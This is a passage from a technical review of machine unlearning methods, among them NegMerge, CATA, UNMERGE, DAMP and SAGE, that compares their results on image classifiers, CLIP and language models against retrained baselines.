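| Plain average | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.17 | −0.2 |
| NegMerge | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

If all four weights equal 1 and α is 0.5, the edited weights are 0.75, 1, 1 and 1.1. The third weight stays at 1 because the three runs did not all move it in the same direction, even though each moved it a long way.

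Kim and colleagues conjecture that entries with a constant sign come from the forget set, which all the runs share, while the others reflect the settings. They acknowledge that the method lacks a theoretical justification. A simple calculation shows that the filter keeps entries that are large compared with their own variation, and that it gets stricter with every added run. Suppose an entry is normally distributed across independent runs. If its mean is as large as its standard deviation, it has the same sign in all of five runs 42 percent of the time, but in all of 30 runs only 0.6 percent of the time. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, the figures are 89 and 50 percent.

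Merging needs little storage, because the engineer keeps only a running sum and a record of the entries whose sign has changed. It also reduces testing, since one merged vector needs 20 trial values of α, compared with 600 for 30 vectors tested separately. However, it requires extra fine-tuning unless the engineer would have trained all the candidates anyway.

### Results on CLIP

Kim and colleagues repeated Ilharco and colleagues' CLIP test, with eight unwanted tasks and ImageNet as the control. They fine-tuned 30 copies per task, varying the strength of the image distortion. The table gives average accuracy on the unwanted tasks. For each model, ImageNet accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points across the three edits.

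| Edit | Smallest CLIP | Middle CLIP | Largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.13% | 55.49% | 65.19% |
| Best single vector | 23.63% | 20.64% | 19.17% |
| Plain average of all vectors | 22.50% | 21.51% | 18.10% |
| NegMerge | 20.76% | 19.24% | 17.32% |

NegMerge improves on the best single vector by 1.4 to 2.9 points. With six other batches of settings on the smallest model, the improvement was 1.0 to 2.1 points, so the main table happens to use the most favourable batch. In the largest model, most of the gain came from two of the eight tasks, scene recognition and one of the two satellite-image collections. On three of the eight, NegMerge did slightly or clearly worse than a single vector.

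The merged vectors changed only 5 to 10 percent of the model's weights. The filter removed less than this suggests, because about 48 percent of the entries were already zero, mostly in layers that Kim and colleagues had frozen. The filter kept between 10 and 18 percent of the weights that training could change. If signs were random, 30 vectors would agree on about one entry in 500 million, so the agreement is not due to chance, but it is unsurprising among runs that share a starting point and a data set. Adding runs beyond the first ten or so made little difference. On the car task, accuracy was 30.5 percent with five vectors, 26.0 percent with 15 and 27.4 percent with 30.

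The discarded entries also contributed to forgetting. When Kim and colleagues subtracted only the entries with conflicting signs, accuracy on cars fell from 59.6 to 40.2 percent. Subtracting only the agreeing entries lowered it to 27.4 percent, with about the same ImageNet accuracy.

The filter helps more with adding vectors than with subtracting them. Adding the best single car vector raised accuracy on cars to 86.6 percent but cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.7 to 52.7 percent. Adding the filtered, merged vector raised accuracy on cars to 87.1 percent and cut ImageNet accuracy only to 61.7 percent. The filter may help less with subtraction because the engineer already limits the side effects through α.

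### The remaining gap to retraining

Kim and colleagues had no retrained CLIP to compare with, but they also edited ordinary image classifiers, for which retrained models exist. They report an average gap, which is the mean of four absolute differences from the retrained model, in percentage points. Three are differences in accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. The fourth is the difference in the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen.

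| Images to forget | Network | Best single vector | NegMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | ResNet-18 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | VGG-16 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | Swin-T | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | ResNet-18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | ResNet-18 | 4.18 | 3.73 |
| Bird species (CUB), random 10% | ResNet-18 | 7.41 | 7.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, random 10% | ResNet-18 | 17.54 | 17.46 |

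NegMerge came closer to retraining in every row, but the size of the gap depends far more on the data set than on the filter. Even in the best row, NegMerge gained by doing less harm to accuracy on other images, not by forgetting better. It classified 92.71 percent of the test set correctly, against 91.49 for the single vector and 94.26 for the retrained model. On the forgotten images, the retrained model scored 94.76 percent, and the single vector came closer to that at 94.85 than NegMerge did at 96.63.

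On Tiny ImageNet, the edit lowered accuracy too much on the retain set (75.95 percent, against 99.98 for the retrained model) and too little on the forgotten images (71.87 percent, against 63.60). No choice of α can fix both errors, because a larger value would reduce retain accuracy further and a smaller one would raise accuracy on the forgotten images.

### Stable directions that the retain set also uses

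Forget vectors from different runs can have matching signs even in entries that matter for the retain set. In the earlier example with two parameters, fine-tuning the final model on the forget set always moves it along the line from (0.1, 0.5) towards (1, 1), whatever the learning rate or the number of steps. Every run gives a positive multiple of (0.9, 0.5), so all signs agree, the filter keeps both entries, and the merged vector points in the same direction as a single run's vector. But the first entry is far too large compared with the second, because the retain set constrains x. The sign test can't detect this because it doesn't use the retain set.

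Tang and colleagues found that NegMerge and a single negated vector both scored well below the best version of their own method, and they attribute the gap to this kind of overlap. On CIFAR-100, with a pretrained network, NegMerge had a tug-of-war score of 0.860 and the single vector 0.858, so the filter made almost no difference.

### Requests that arrive one after another

Requests to remove data arrive at different times, so a model may have to go through several removals. *ICCU* (2026) proposes that the outcome should not depend on the order of the requests, and that a new removal should neither undo an earlier one nor reduce the model's general ability. Methods that keep training the model have trouble preserving that ability. The MUSE researchers split a set of news articles into four parts and removed them in turn with gradient ascent and its variants. The model's usefulness fell significantly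 as the requests accumulated. In a newer test of four requests, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that the retained-knowledge score under SimNPO, a relative of NPO, fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the last.

Subtraction can run into the same trouble if each vector starts from the model that the previous edits left behind, as in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). Suppose an engineer has subtracted α·v_1 and now takes one fine-tuning step on the second forget set. If H_2 is the Hessian of that set's loss, the new vector is

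v_2 + ηα·H_2·v_1,

where v_2 is the vector that the original model would have given. The extra term depends on which request came first. Measuring every vector from the same original model removes it.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, take this second route for CLIP. For each request, they fine-tune the original image encoder on the new forget set, keep the largest 30 percent of the vector's entries and store the result beside those of earlier requests. (The stored vectors are themselves a privacy risk.) Then they hold a vote on every weight:

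1. Add up the entries from all requests. The sign of the total wins, so large entries count for more than small ones.
2. Drop the entries with the losing sign.
3. Average the remaining non-zero entries.
4. Multiply the merged vector by 0.7 and subtract it from the original model.

Each new request repeats the vote over the whole collection, and the final model is the same for any order of requests.

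Suppose the three vectors in the table above now represent three separate requests. Keeping the two largest entries of each by magnitude leaves (0.6, 0, 0.5, 0), (0.3, 0, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.4, 0). The third entries sum to 0.5, which is positive, so CATA drops the −0.4 and averages the other two to get 0.45. The merged vector is (0.5, 0, 0.45, 0). For the third request, this is worse than leaving the third weight unchanged, because subtracting the request's own vector would raise that weight and subtracting the merged vector lowers it. CATA therefore relies on the outvoted request not needing its own change to that weight.

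### How far forgotten classes came back

Lin and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes one at a time: tailed frog, diamondback, barn spider, briard and Dungeness crab. A later edit might restore a class removed earlier, so the table shows the largest rise in accuracy, in percentage points, on any removed class between its own removal and the end of the series. It also shows the final accuracy on the other ImageNet classes.

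| Method | Smallest CLIP: largest rise | Smallest CLIP: other classes | Largest CLIP: largest rise | Largest CLIP: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 59.36% | – | 71.72% |
| CATA | 0 | 54.33% | 8 | 70.22% |
| Plain average of the vectors | 16 | 57.75% | 6 | 71.33% |
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 44.01% | 4 | 6.04% |
| LIP | 74 | 0.01% | 48 | 0.04% |

LIP, which edits the text side of CLIP, raised accuracy on the tailed frog from 0 to 74 percent, but this is probably a symptom of collapse rather than returning knowledge. The original model recognised only 64 percent of those frogs, and LIP had destroyed the model's ability to recognise nearly everything else. A model that labelled three quarters of all pictures "tailed frog" would produce almost exactly these numbers.

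Lin and colleagues summarise the return of removed classes by the average absolute change in accuracy per class, which is 0.00 and 1.60 points for CATA and 1.20 and 4.40 for gradient ascent. A class whose accuracy falls further after its removal therefore counts as much as one whose accuracy recovers. With gradient ascent on the largest CLIP, most of the 4.40 points are further declines, and the only class that rose gained 4 points. CATA's 1.60 comes from a single class that rose from 0 to 8 percent, or four of 50 test images. On these figures, CATA's clear advantage over gradient ascent is that it leaves the rest of the model usable.

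The average also leaves out a class's accuracy between its removal and the last step. On CIFAR-100 with the largest CLIP, accuracy on "bed" was 90 percent before any edit and 0 after its removal. It was then 26, 24 and 25 percent over the next three requests, and 4 percent at the end. A company that had promised to remove the class would have broken its promise for most of the series. The same series lowered accuracy on the other classes from 74.88 to 50.55 percent, a much larger loss than on ImageNet.

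The main evidence for the vote is the comparison with plain averaging, but it is flawed because both methods used the same scale of 0.7, which made plain averaging's edit weaker. After five requests, if only one request changes a weight, plain averaging applies a fifth of that change, whereas CATA divides by the number of agreeing entries and applies it in full. The crab shows the effect because it came last, so no later request could have restored it. Plain averaging left it at 34 percent on the smallest CLIP and 46 percent on the largest, against 2 and 10 percent for CATA. Some of the 16-point return of the tailed frog may have the same cause. Increasing α with the number of requests would have separated the effect of weak edits from that of conflicting ones.

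A longer series that removed ten classes from the smallest CLIP model went better. Accuracy on a removed class never rose by more than 4 points afterward, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 59.46 to 55.16 percent.

The edits also lowered accuracy on classes that nobody had yet asked to remove. In the five-class series on the smallest CLIP, removing the frog, the snake and the spider cut accuracy on the crab from 90 to 58 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in models that answer questions about images, in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*. They trained one adapter per request with existing unlearning methods, always from the same base model. When they left out one request's adapter and merged the rest, the model still partly forgot that request's material. They treat this as a benefit, though for a data-level request it is an error.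 Their method keeps the shared directions and suppresses those that cancel out. After 100 requests to Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy fell from 89.1 to 28.7 percent on image questions about the latest forget set, and from 88.1 to 75.6 percent on retained material.

Lin and colleagues aim to match a retrained model but did not train one, so their results cannot show whether zero is the right accuracy for a removed class. Such a comparison is feasible on a smaller scale, since *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removes 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80 and compares its method with retraining over the rounds. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss over T requests, but it covers only a plain sum of the vectors, without the vote, and two of its three terms grow in proportion to T. They state that CATA gives no formal guarantee of deletion.

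### Extrapolating the training path backwards

An ordinary forget vector uses only the weights at the start and end of a fine-tuning run. *Learning to Rewind via Iterative Prediction of Past Weights for Practical Unlearning* (Jang, Kim and Youn, 2025) also uses the weights in between. The paper treats subtraction as moving backwards along a straight line through the start and end of the run. Since training paths bend, its method tries to follow the curve instead.

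The one-parameter model from the first section shows the difference. Its parameter is 6 after training, the forget set contains only the number 12, and the learning rate is 0.1. Fine-tuning moves the parameter to 6.6 and then to 7.14, so each step is 0.9 times as long as the one before. A straight line through the first two points leads back to 5.4. On the curve, the preceding step would have been 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 long, which leads back to 5.33. Just under four steps back along the curve reach 3, the retrained value.

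For real networks, Jang and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this prediction. It takes a single weight's recent values and the changes between them, and estimates the weight's value several epochs earlier. They trained it on weight histories from many networks and data sets, which were originally collected to forecast future weights and so speed up training. To remove a forget set, the procedure fine-tunes a copy of the model on that set for a few epochs, records every weight after each epoch, predicts the earlier weights, and sets the model's weights to the predicted values. It then repeats these steps from the new weights.

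The method assumes that the trained model lies on the path that training on the forget set alone would follow from the retrained model. This is true with one parameter, but with two, the backward path from (0.1, 0.5) stays on the line through (1, 1) and never passes through the retrained model at (0, 0), because the retain set also influenced the original training. Even on the right path, the procedure needs a stopping rule; in the toy model, the path continues past 3.

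In their main experiment, Jang and colleagues had ResNet-18 forget a random half of CIFAR-10. They stopped every method once its error on the forget set reached the retrained model's. A developer without a retrained model could not use this stopping rule.

| Model | Retain set | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 99.96% | 99.98% | 94.38% |
| Retrained | 99.92% | 91.89% | 91.45% |
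| Backward prediction | 92.24% | 91.69% | 85.04% |
| Negated task vector | 92.03% | 91.46% | 83.29% |
| Gradient ascent | 91.26% | 91.41% | 85.01% |

Backward prediction did no better than gradient ascent on the test set. It beat the negated task vector by 1.75 points, which is small compared with its remaining 6.4-point gap to retraining. The standard deviation of its test accuracy across five trials was 1.1 points.

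Jang and colleagues consider this experiment insufficient, so they also tested whether unlearning repairs the harm done by bad data. They gave 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and then made the model forget those images. Backward prediction raised test accuracy noticeably and kept it up as the forgetting continued, whereas the negated task vector raised it slightly before it declined. Wrong labels are probably a favourable case for any such method, since they contradict the retain set and training on them moves the weights in directions that help little in classifying the correctly labelled images.

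## Solving for the forget vector layer by layer

UNMERGE, a method by Tang and colleagues, takes the total change that training made to the weights and solves in each layer for the part to subtract, without fine-tuning on the forget set. The calculation also uses the retain set, so it can subtract less in directions that matter for performance on that set.

### A layer's weights change only along its inputs

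A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δ·xᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. For instance, if x = (3, 1, 0) and δ = (2, −1), the rows are (6, 2, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). Each training step adds a multiple of such a matrix, so each row of the total change is a weighted sum of the inputs the layer received. If the third entry was zero in every input, the third column of W never changed. Convolutional layers work the same way, with each flattened image patch as an input vector.

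In a deep network, a layer's inputs shift during training because the earlier layers are also changing. The change in the layer's weights therefore lies only approximately in the span of its inputs in the finished network. Tang and colleagues assume the error is of order η², where η is the learning rate. The assumption is reasonable for gentle fine-tuning, but they treat it only as a heuristic for networks trained from scratch.

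If the assumption holds, the forget set's contribution to a layer lies in the directions of that layer's inputs on forget images. A few directions account for most of the variation in these inputs. UNMERGE uses at most 128 directions per layer in ResNet-50, although the inputs to some layers have more than 4,000 dimensions.

### From activations to a vector

1. Compute τ_m = θ_D − θ_init, where θ_init is the network before training on the data set, usually a public pretrained model. For a network trained from scratch, set θ_init to zero.
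2. Run the forget and retain images through the trained network and record the inputs to each layer.
3. In each layer, find a few orthogonal directions that describe the forget inputs and a few that describe the retain inputs. Store them as the columns of two matrices, Q_f and Q_r.
4. Write the layer's forget vector as v_f = B·Q_fᵀ. The matrix B has one row per output of the layer and one column per forget direction, and it is the only unknown.
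5. Choose the B that minimises the objective below.
6. Subtract α·v_f from the layer's weights.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the retain directions, along which the retain inputs vary most. The forget directions can be found in three ways. The PCA variant applies PCA to the forget inputs, so it can pick up edges and textures that occur in all photographs. The class variant trains a simple linear classifier to separate each forgotten class from the retain inputs and uses the classifier's weights as a direction. The cluster variant does the same for groups that an algorithm finds among the forget inputs, so it needs no class labels.

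Let P_f = Q_f·Q_fᵀ and P_r = Q_r·Q_rᵀ be the projections onto the two sets of directions, and let ‖·‖² be the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The objective for each layer is

‖(τ_m − v_f)·P_f‖² + λ‖v_f·P_r‖² + γ‖v_f‖².

The first term is small if the change that remains after subtraction barely responds to forget inputs. The second, the retain term, is small if the subtracted vector barely responds to retain inputs. The third limits the vector's overall size. With C = Q_fᵀ·Q_r, the objective reduces to

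‖τ_m·Q_f − B‖² + λ‖B·C‖² + γ‖B‖²,

and setting its gradient to zero gives

B = τ_m·Q_f·((1 + γ)·I + λ·C·Cᵀ)⁻¹.

This formula applies a separate gain to each of a set of directions within the forget subspace. Let σ be the cosine of the angle between such a direction and the retain subspace, so that σ = 0 means no overlap and σ = 1 means that the retain subspace contains the direction. The gain is

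1 / (1 + γ + λσ²).

For example, with γ = 0.1 and λ = 4, the gain is 0.91 for a direction with σ = 0 and 0.20 for one with σ = 1. If τ_m has size 2 along both directions, the forget vector has size 1.82 along the first and 0.39 along the second. Subtracting it with α = 1.1 leaves nothing along the first direction and 1.57 along the second.

The exact correction for quadratic losses has a similar form. If the retain and forget losses have curvatures h_r and h_f along a direction, it multiplies a clean-checkpoint vector by 1/(1 + h_r/h_f), which gave 0.1 and 0.5 in the two-parameter example. UNMERGE replaces the curvature ratio with γ + λσ², which avoids computing a Hessian. However, σ depends only on whether the retain subspace contains a direction, not on how strongly the retain set constrains it. The gain also applies to everything training changed along that direction, including the retain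 set's contribution.

Tang and colleagues prove two bounds that connect the objective to the layer's behaviour. For PCA directions, let ν₁ and μ₁ be the largest mean squares of the forget and retain inputs along any direction, and let ν′ and μ′ be the largest among the directions that the two bases leave out. Then

average of ‖(τ_m − αv_f)·x‖² over forget inputs ≤ ν₁‖(τ_m − αv_f)·P_f‖² + ν′‖τ_m − αv_f‖²

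average of ‖αv_f·x‖² over retain inputs ≤ α²(μ₁‖v_f·P_r‖² + μ′‖v_f‖²).

The first inequality limits how strongly the remaining change responds to forget images, and the second limits the damage to retain images. Zero response to forget images is not quite the right target, since a retrained network still responds to features that trees share with other pictures. Both bounds also treat each layer in isolation, ignoring how edits to earlier layers alter its inputs. In practice, the best α was larger than the first bound suggests. For two variants on pretrained networks, the best α removed about 1.7 times the measured change along directions with no overlap. Tang and colleagues attribute this to forget signal outside the chosen directions.

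### An earlier method based on projection

When θ_init is zero, τ_m is simply θ_D, and UNMERGE multiplies the trained weights by a matrix that filters part of the layer's input. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, had already used an edit of this kind to remove image classes. Their method finds the principal directions of the forget and retain inputs and weights each one by the share s of the variance that it explains:

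weight = a·s / ((a − 1)·s + 1)

The engineer sets one value of the scale a for the forget directions and another for the retain directions. The weighted directions form two matrices, P_f and P_r, and the edited layer behaves as if it received x − (I − P_r)·P_f·x instead of x.

For the cat class in CIFAR-10, the best scales were 3 for the forget directions and 100 for the retain directions. With these values, a direction that explains half of the forget variance and none of the retain variance loses 75 percent of its strength. If the same direction also explains 1 percent of the retain variance, it loses only 37 percent, because the large retain scale protects even minor retain directions.

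Kodge and colleagues choose the two scales by grid search, maximising the product of retain accuracy and (one minus forget accuracy), so they need no retrained model. On ImageNet, they removed single classes from a vision Transformer using about 1,500 training images. Average accuracy fell from 80.6 to 0.2 percent on the removed class and from 80.0 to 78.5 percent on the other classes. They had no retrained ImageNet model for comparison, but they did have one for CIFAR-10, where both the edited and retrained networks labelled many of the cat pictures as other animals.

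### Results on image classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested UNMERGE mainly on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100 they removed trees, aquatic mammals or vehicles, each a group of five classes. On Tiny ImageNet they removed ten classes of dogs and cats or ten classes of arthropods. They tuned each method on trees and on dogs and cats, then transferred the settings to the other groups with small changes. These are the tug-of-war scores for networks that started from pretrained weights, where 1 means that all accuracies match the retrained model's:

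| Method | CIFAR-100, mean of three groups | Tiny ImageNet, dogs and cats | Tiny ImageNet, arthropods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated task vector | 0.858 | 0.789 | 0.752 |
| NegMerge | 0.860 | 0.816 | 0.789 |
| SalUn | 0.937 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| Projection (*Deep Unlearning*) | 0.962 | 0.819 | 0.725 |
| UNMERGE, PCA | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| UNMERGE, clusters | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| UNMERGE, classes | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

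The best UNMERGE variant beats every rival in each column, by 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and by much more on Tiny ImageNet. But the best variant differs between columns, and an engineer has to choose one in advance. With pretrained networks, the class variant did worse than the projection on CIFAR-100. When the networks were trained from scratch, the class variant was the best of all methods, with 0.991 on CIFAR-100 and 0.915 on dogs and cats, while the other two variants did worse than SalUn on Tiny ImageNet. Tang and colleagues recommend the class variant when the starting weights are unknown.

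The lead on pretrained CIFAR-100 also depends on the training run. Over three random seeds on the trees task, the projection and the best UNMERGE variant nearly tied, averaging 0.974 and 0.972. When the model was trained from scratch, the class variant kept a clear lead, 0.976 to 0.944. Results on a vision Transformer were also close, with 0.9975 for the cluster variant and 0.9949 for SalUn, but that comparison did not include the projection.

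The projection did better on membership inference for the trees task. Attack accuracy on its model differed from that on the retrained model by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.070 to 0.078 for UNMERGE. For models trained from scratch, the gaps were 0.017 for the projection and 0.026 for the best UNMERGE variant. UNMERGE did better on dogs and cats with pretrained weights, with gaps of 0.009 to 0.020, compared with 0.254 for the projection.

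All these comparisons use scales chosen with the retrained model and the test set. For class removal, Tang and colleagues also tried a rule that a developer could follow, taking the smallest α that brings accuracy on the forget set down to 1 percent. On the trees task, this rule gave the best score in five of six configurations and scored 0.003 below the best in the sixth. It was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. For the cluster variant, no α they tried brought accuracy down to 1 percent, and for the PCA variant on arthropods, the rule scored 0.15 below the best.

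### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which terms of the objective matter, Tang and colleagues removed them one at a time and tuned α again for each version. These are the scores on the trees task with pretrained weights:

| Variant | First term only | First and size terms | First and retain terms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.480 | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Clusters | 0.616 | 0.690 | 0.978 | 0.970 |
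| Classes | 0.809 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.946 |

The retain term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, the network loses accuracy on data outside the forget set. The term matters most for the PCA variant, whose directions overlap most with the retain set. This supports the view that overlap with the retain set also explains the weak scores of the negated task vector and NegMerge.

The edit behind the reported scores does not fully match the closed-form solution. Tang and colleagues start from B = τ_m·Q_f and take 100 small optimisation steps, each of which can move an entry by at most about 0.001. For the class and cluster variants, using a close approximation of the exact solution instead makes little difference. For the PCA variant on a network trained from scratch, the exact solution at the same settings leaves the model almost unchanged, because the reported method's forgetting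 came from the 0.36 percent of entries that were still far from their optimum after the 100 steps. Even with settings tuned for it, the exact solution failed in that case, scoring 0.65. On pretrained networks, the tuned exact solution beat the reported method, scoring 0.991 against 0.987 for the PCA variant, 0.996 against 0.965 for cluster and 0.999 against 0.942 for class. These results come from one seed on one task.

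The method worked about as well without the starting checkpoint. When the researchers set θ_init to zero for a pretrained network and retuned α, the cluster variant stayed at 0.964, the class variant rose to 0.963, and the PCA variant fell to 0.942. But when they used the wrong checkpoint, another public set of ResNet-50 weights, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.47, because the subtracted vector then contained the difference between two unrelated training runs.

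### Early and late layers

UNMERGE works best when it leaves most of the network unchanged. ResNet-50 has 53 convolutional layers, and skipping the first 35 or 40 preserved the forgetting while raising accuracy on the retain and test sets by 2 to 5 points. This is because forget directions overlap more with the retain subspace in early layers. The average overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first two of the network's four blocks and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last. Early layers detect edges and textures used to recognise every class, while late layers respond to parts and whole objects. Forgetting a colour or a texture would probably mean editing earlier layers.

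On a smaller network, VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, Kodge and colleagues instead got the most complete forgetting by editing every layer. Their method also changed the late layers most, and including the early layers barely hurt performance on the other classes. This may be because their large retain scale already shrinks the edits to almost nothing wherever the two sets overlap, so skipping the early layers helps less.

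### Forgetting in the features or only at the output

A network can stop predicting a class while its internal features still represent it. The simplest way to do this is with a logit mask, which sets the scores of the forgotten classes to minus infinity and leaves the weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that on class-level requests, a mask matches retraining on both the tug-of-war score and membership inference. We therefore can't conclude from high values on these measures that an edit changed more than the output.

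Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, argue that several popular methods partly rely on such a shortcut. In their tests on a small convolutional network, these methods pushed the final layer's bias for the forgotten class far below zero, which makes the class unlikely to win whatever the features contain. Their own method, DAMP, leaves the biases alone and edits the weights at five depths of the network:

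1. Average the inputs of each class at that depth. Let μ be the average for the forgotten class.
2. Subtract from μ its best approximation by a weighted sum of the retain classes' averages. Scale the remainder to length 1 and call it q.
3. Multiply the next layer's weights by I − α·q·qᵀ. For several forgotten classes, use an orthogonal set of such directions.

DAMP also has a formula for α. If a linear classifier can distinguish forget from retain images with accuracy a at stage ℓ of L, then α = (2a − 1)·ℓ/L, with negative values set to zero. At stage 3 of 5, an accuracy of 0.9 gives α = 0.48. Hatami and colleagues describe this rule as free of tunable parameters, but they raised α by hand in some experiments, such as adding 3.0 to every value for a vision Transformer on Tiny ImageNet. Any α above 1 reverses the sign of the layer's response to a direction instead of just removing the response.

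DAMP reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero in all 24 combinations of network, data set and number of classes. The table gives accuracy on the remaining classes in five of the cases with several classes to forget.

| Network and data | Retrained | Logit mask | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.96% | 89.36% | 83.92% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.55% | 60.01% | 60.84% |
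| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.15% | 53.45% | 52.12% |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 68.13% | 67.96% | 67.42% |
| Small network, Tiny ImageNet | 54.69% | 54.92% | 34.68% |

The mask kept more accuracy than DAMP in 19 of the 24 combinations, so the case for DAMP depends on its effect on the network's internal features. Hatami and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features at each depth of the small network and found that DAMP made the forgotten classes harder to detect without a comparable loss for the other classes.

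The small network probably failed on Tiny ImageNet because its last stage has only 128 features. The 190 remaining classes have 190 averages, which will normally span all 128 dimensions, so the second step leaves no remainder except rounding error. The same network did well on CIFAR-100, where fewer than 100 classes remain. The method also represents each class by a single average, which Hatami and colleagues name as a weakness for classes that contain several distinct kinds of image.

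Tang and colleagues also tested the features by measuring the distance between the forget and retain images in the last layer before the output. A network that has learned trees keeps the two groups apart, while one that has never trained on trees tends to mix them, placing trees among the classes they resemble. They computed four such distances for each edited model and averaged their relative differences from the retrained model's.

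For CIFAR-100 networks trained from scratch, the unedited model differed by 67 percent. The class and cluster variants of UNMERGE reduced this to about 10 percent, and the projection reduced it to about 50. Random Label and SalUn raised it above 100 percent, because training on wrong labels gives the forgotten images a new and distinctive position. With pretrained weights, the unedited network differed by only 22 percent and the best edit by 25, so no method improved on the unedited network in this test.

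A small difference can also come from general damage. For models trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, the projection came closest to the retrained model, with a difference of 3.6 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the class variant of UNMERGE. But the resulting model still recognised 18 percent of the forgotten images and lost 7 points of test accuracy. A matching distance also doesn't mean that the class information is gone, since a linear classifier could still recover the forgotten classes from the features of every approximate method that Tang and colleagues tested.

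### A small test on a language model

Tang and colleagues also tried UNMERGE on TOFU, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20 authors to forget. The plain PCA variant failed because the forget directions overlapped almost completely with the retain directions (0.87 to 0.91), so the probability of correct answers fell equally for forgotten and remaining authors. The directions from linear classifiers overlapped little, but they captured only 1 to 8 percent of the variation in the forget inputs, and the model lost knowledge it was meant to keep before it had forgotten enough.

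The successful version removed the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget inputs, then found 64 directions in what was left. The researchers set λ to zero, so this hard exclusion replaced the retain term that was very important for images.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of correct answers, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.951 |
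| UNMERGE | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.200 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.037 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.650 | 0.124 |

Both UNMERGE and RMU pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and their scores are too close to rank. RMU pushed the probability of correct answers well below the retrained model's, while UNMERGE left it somewhat above. The setup favoured UNMERGE in one respect, because the researchers tuned it lightly using the retrained model but ran RMU at its default settings. They used one model and one seed, and did not compare UNMERGE with vectors measured from a clean checkpoint.

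The best scale was α = 64, compared with at most 2.5 for images. The directions left after the exclusion contain very little of the change made by training, so the edit must extrapolate far beyond that change. Such an extrapolation is hard to interpret as recovering the forget set's contribution, even though the edited model's answers resemble the retrained model's.

### Cleaning up the update from another method

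The retain term can also repair an edit that some other method has already made. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, take the difference Δ between a language model's weights before and after unlearning and look for a nearby update T that disturbs retain inputs less. For each layer, they minimise

‖T − Δ‖² + λ‖X·T‖²,

where X contains the layer's inputs on a sample of retain data, 128 examples by default. SAGE keeps only the strongest directions in X, which together hold 90 percent of its energy. The solution multiplies the update along each of these directions by 1/(1 + λσ²) and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula looks like UNMERGE's, but here σ is a singular value, which measures the strength of the retain inputs along a direction and can exceed 1. In the last step, the engineer multiplies the cleaned update by a scale α to restore the original amount of forgetting.

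For a linear layer with squared error, σ² is the curvature of the retain loss, so this shrinkage approximates the exact correction. In the two-parameter example, the retain curvatures are 9 and 1, fine-tuning the final model gives the vector (0.9, 0.5), and the ideal offset is (0.1, 0.5). With λ = 10, shrinking the vector gives (0.0099, 0.0455), and multiplying the result by 11 gives (0.109, 0.500). No multiple of the original vector comes nearly as close to the ideal offset. The example is favourable because its forget loss curves equally in both directions.

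Zhang and colleagues applied SAGE to six unlearning methods on TOFU, with three sizes of Llama model and all three forget sets. They measured extraction strength, which is how much the model can still reproduce. On the remaining authors, the average rose from 0.587 to 0.741. On the forgotten authors it went from 0.127 to 0.123, so the gain did not come from weaker forgetting. The methods that had done the most damage improved the most. For NPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, with 10 authors to forget, extraction strength on the remaining authors rose from 0.140 to 0.543.

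In one test on the smallest model, the strength of the penalty, λ, mattered little once it was above zero. The retain score was 0.629 with λ = 0, 0.722 with λ = 0.01 and 0.736 with λ = 10. This suggests that at the default λ = 5, SAGE almost entirely removes the update along the strongest retain directions, although Zhang and colleagues present the gradual shrinkage as an advantage over a hard projection.

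SAGE didn't help everywhere. RMU had done almost no damage when it made the 8-billion-parameter model forget 20 authors, and cleaning its update with SAGE lowered model utility from 0.652 to 0.626. With NPO on the smallest model and the same forget set, SAGE increased the size of the privacy leak from 2 to 14 percent. On the Harry Potter novels in MUSE, an update from the method PDU had nearly destroyed retained knowledge. SAGE raised the ROUGE score for that knowledge from 0.042 to 0.605, but the privacy leak grew from 54 to 71 percent.

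None of the updates in these tests came from subtracting a forget vector. SAGE could be applied to −α·v_f without modification. The negated task vector would be an obvious candidate, since it lost more than half of the retained knowledge on the largest TOFU task.

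## What removal costs compared with retraining

Retraining a large language model from scratch takes far more compute than almost any removal method. A developer who has a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the forget set can instead resume training from there without that data, and this is often a fairer baseline for removal methods.

### An estimate in arithmetic operations

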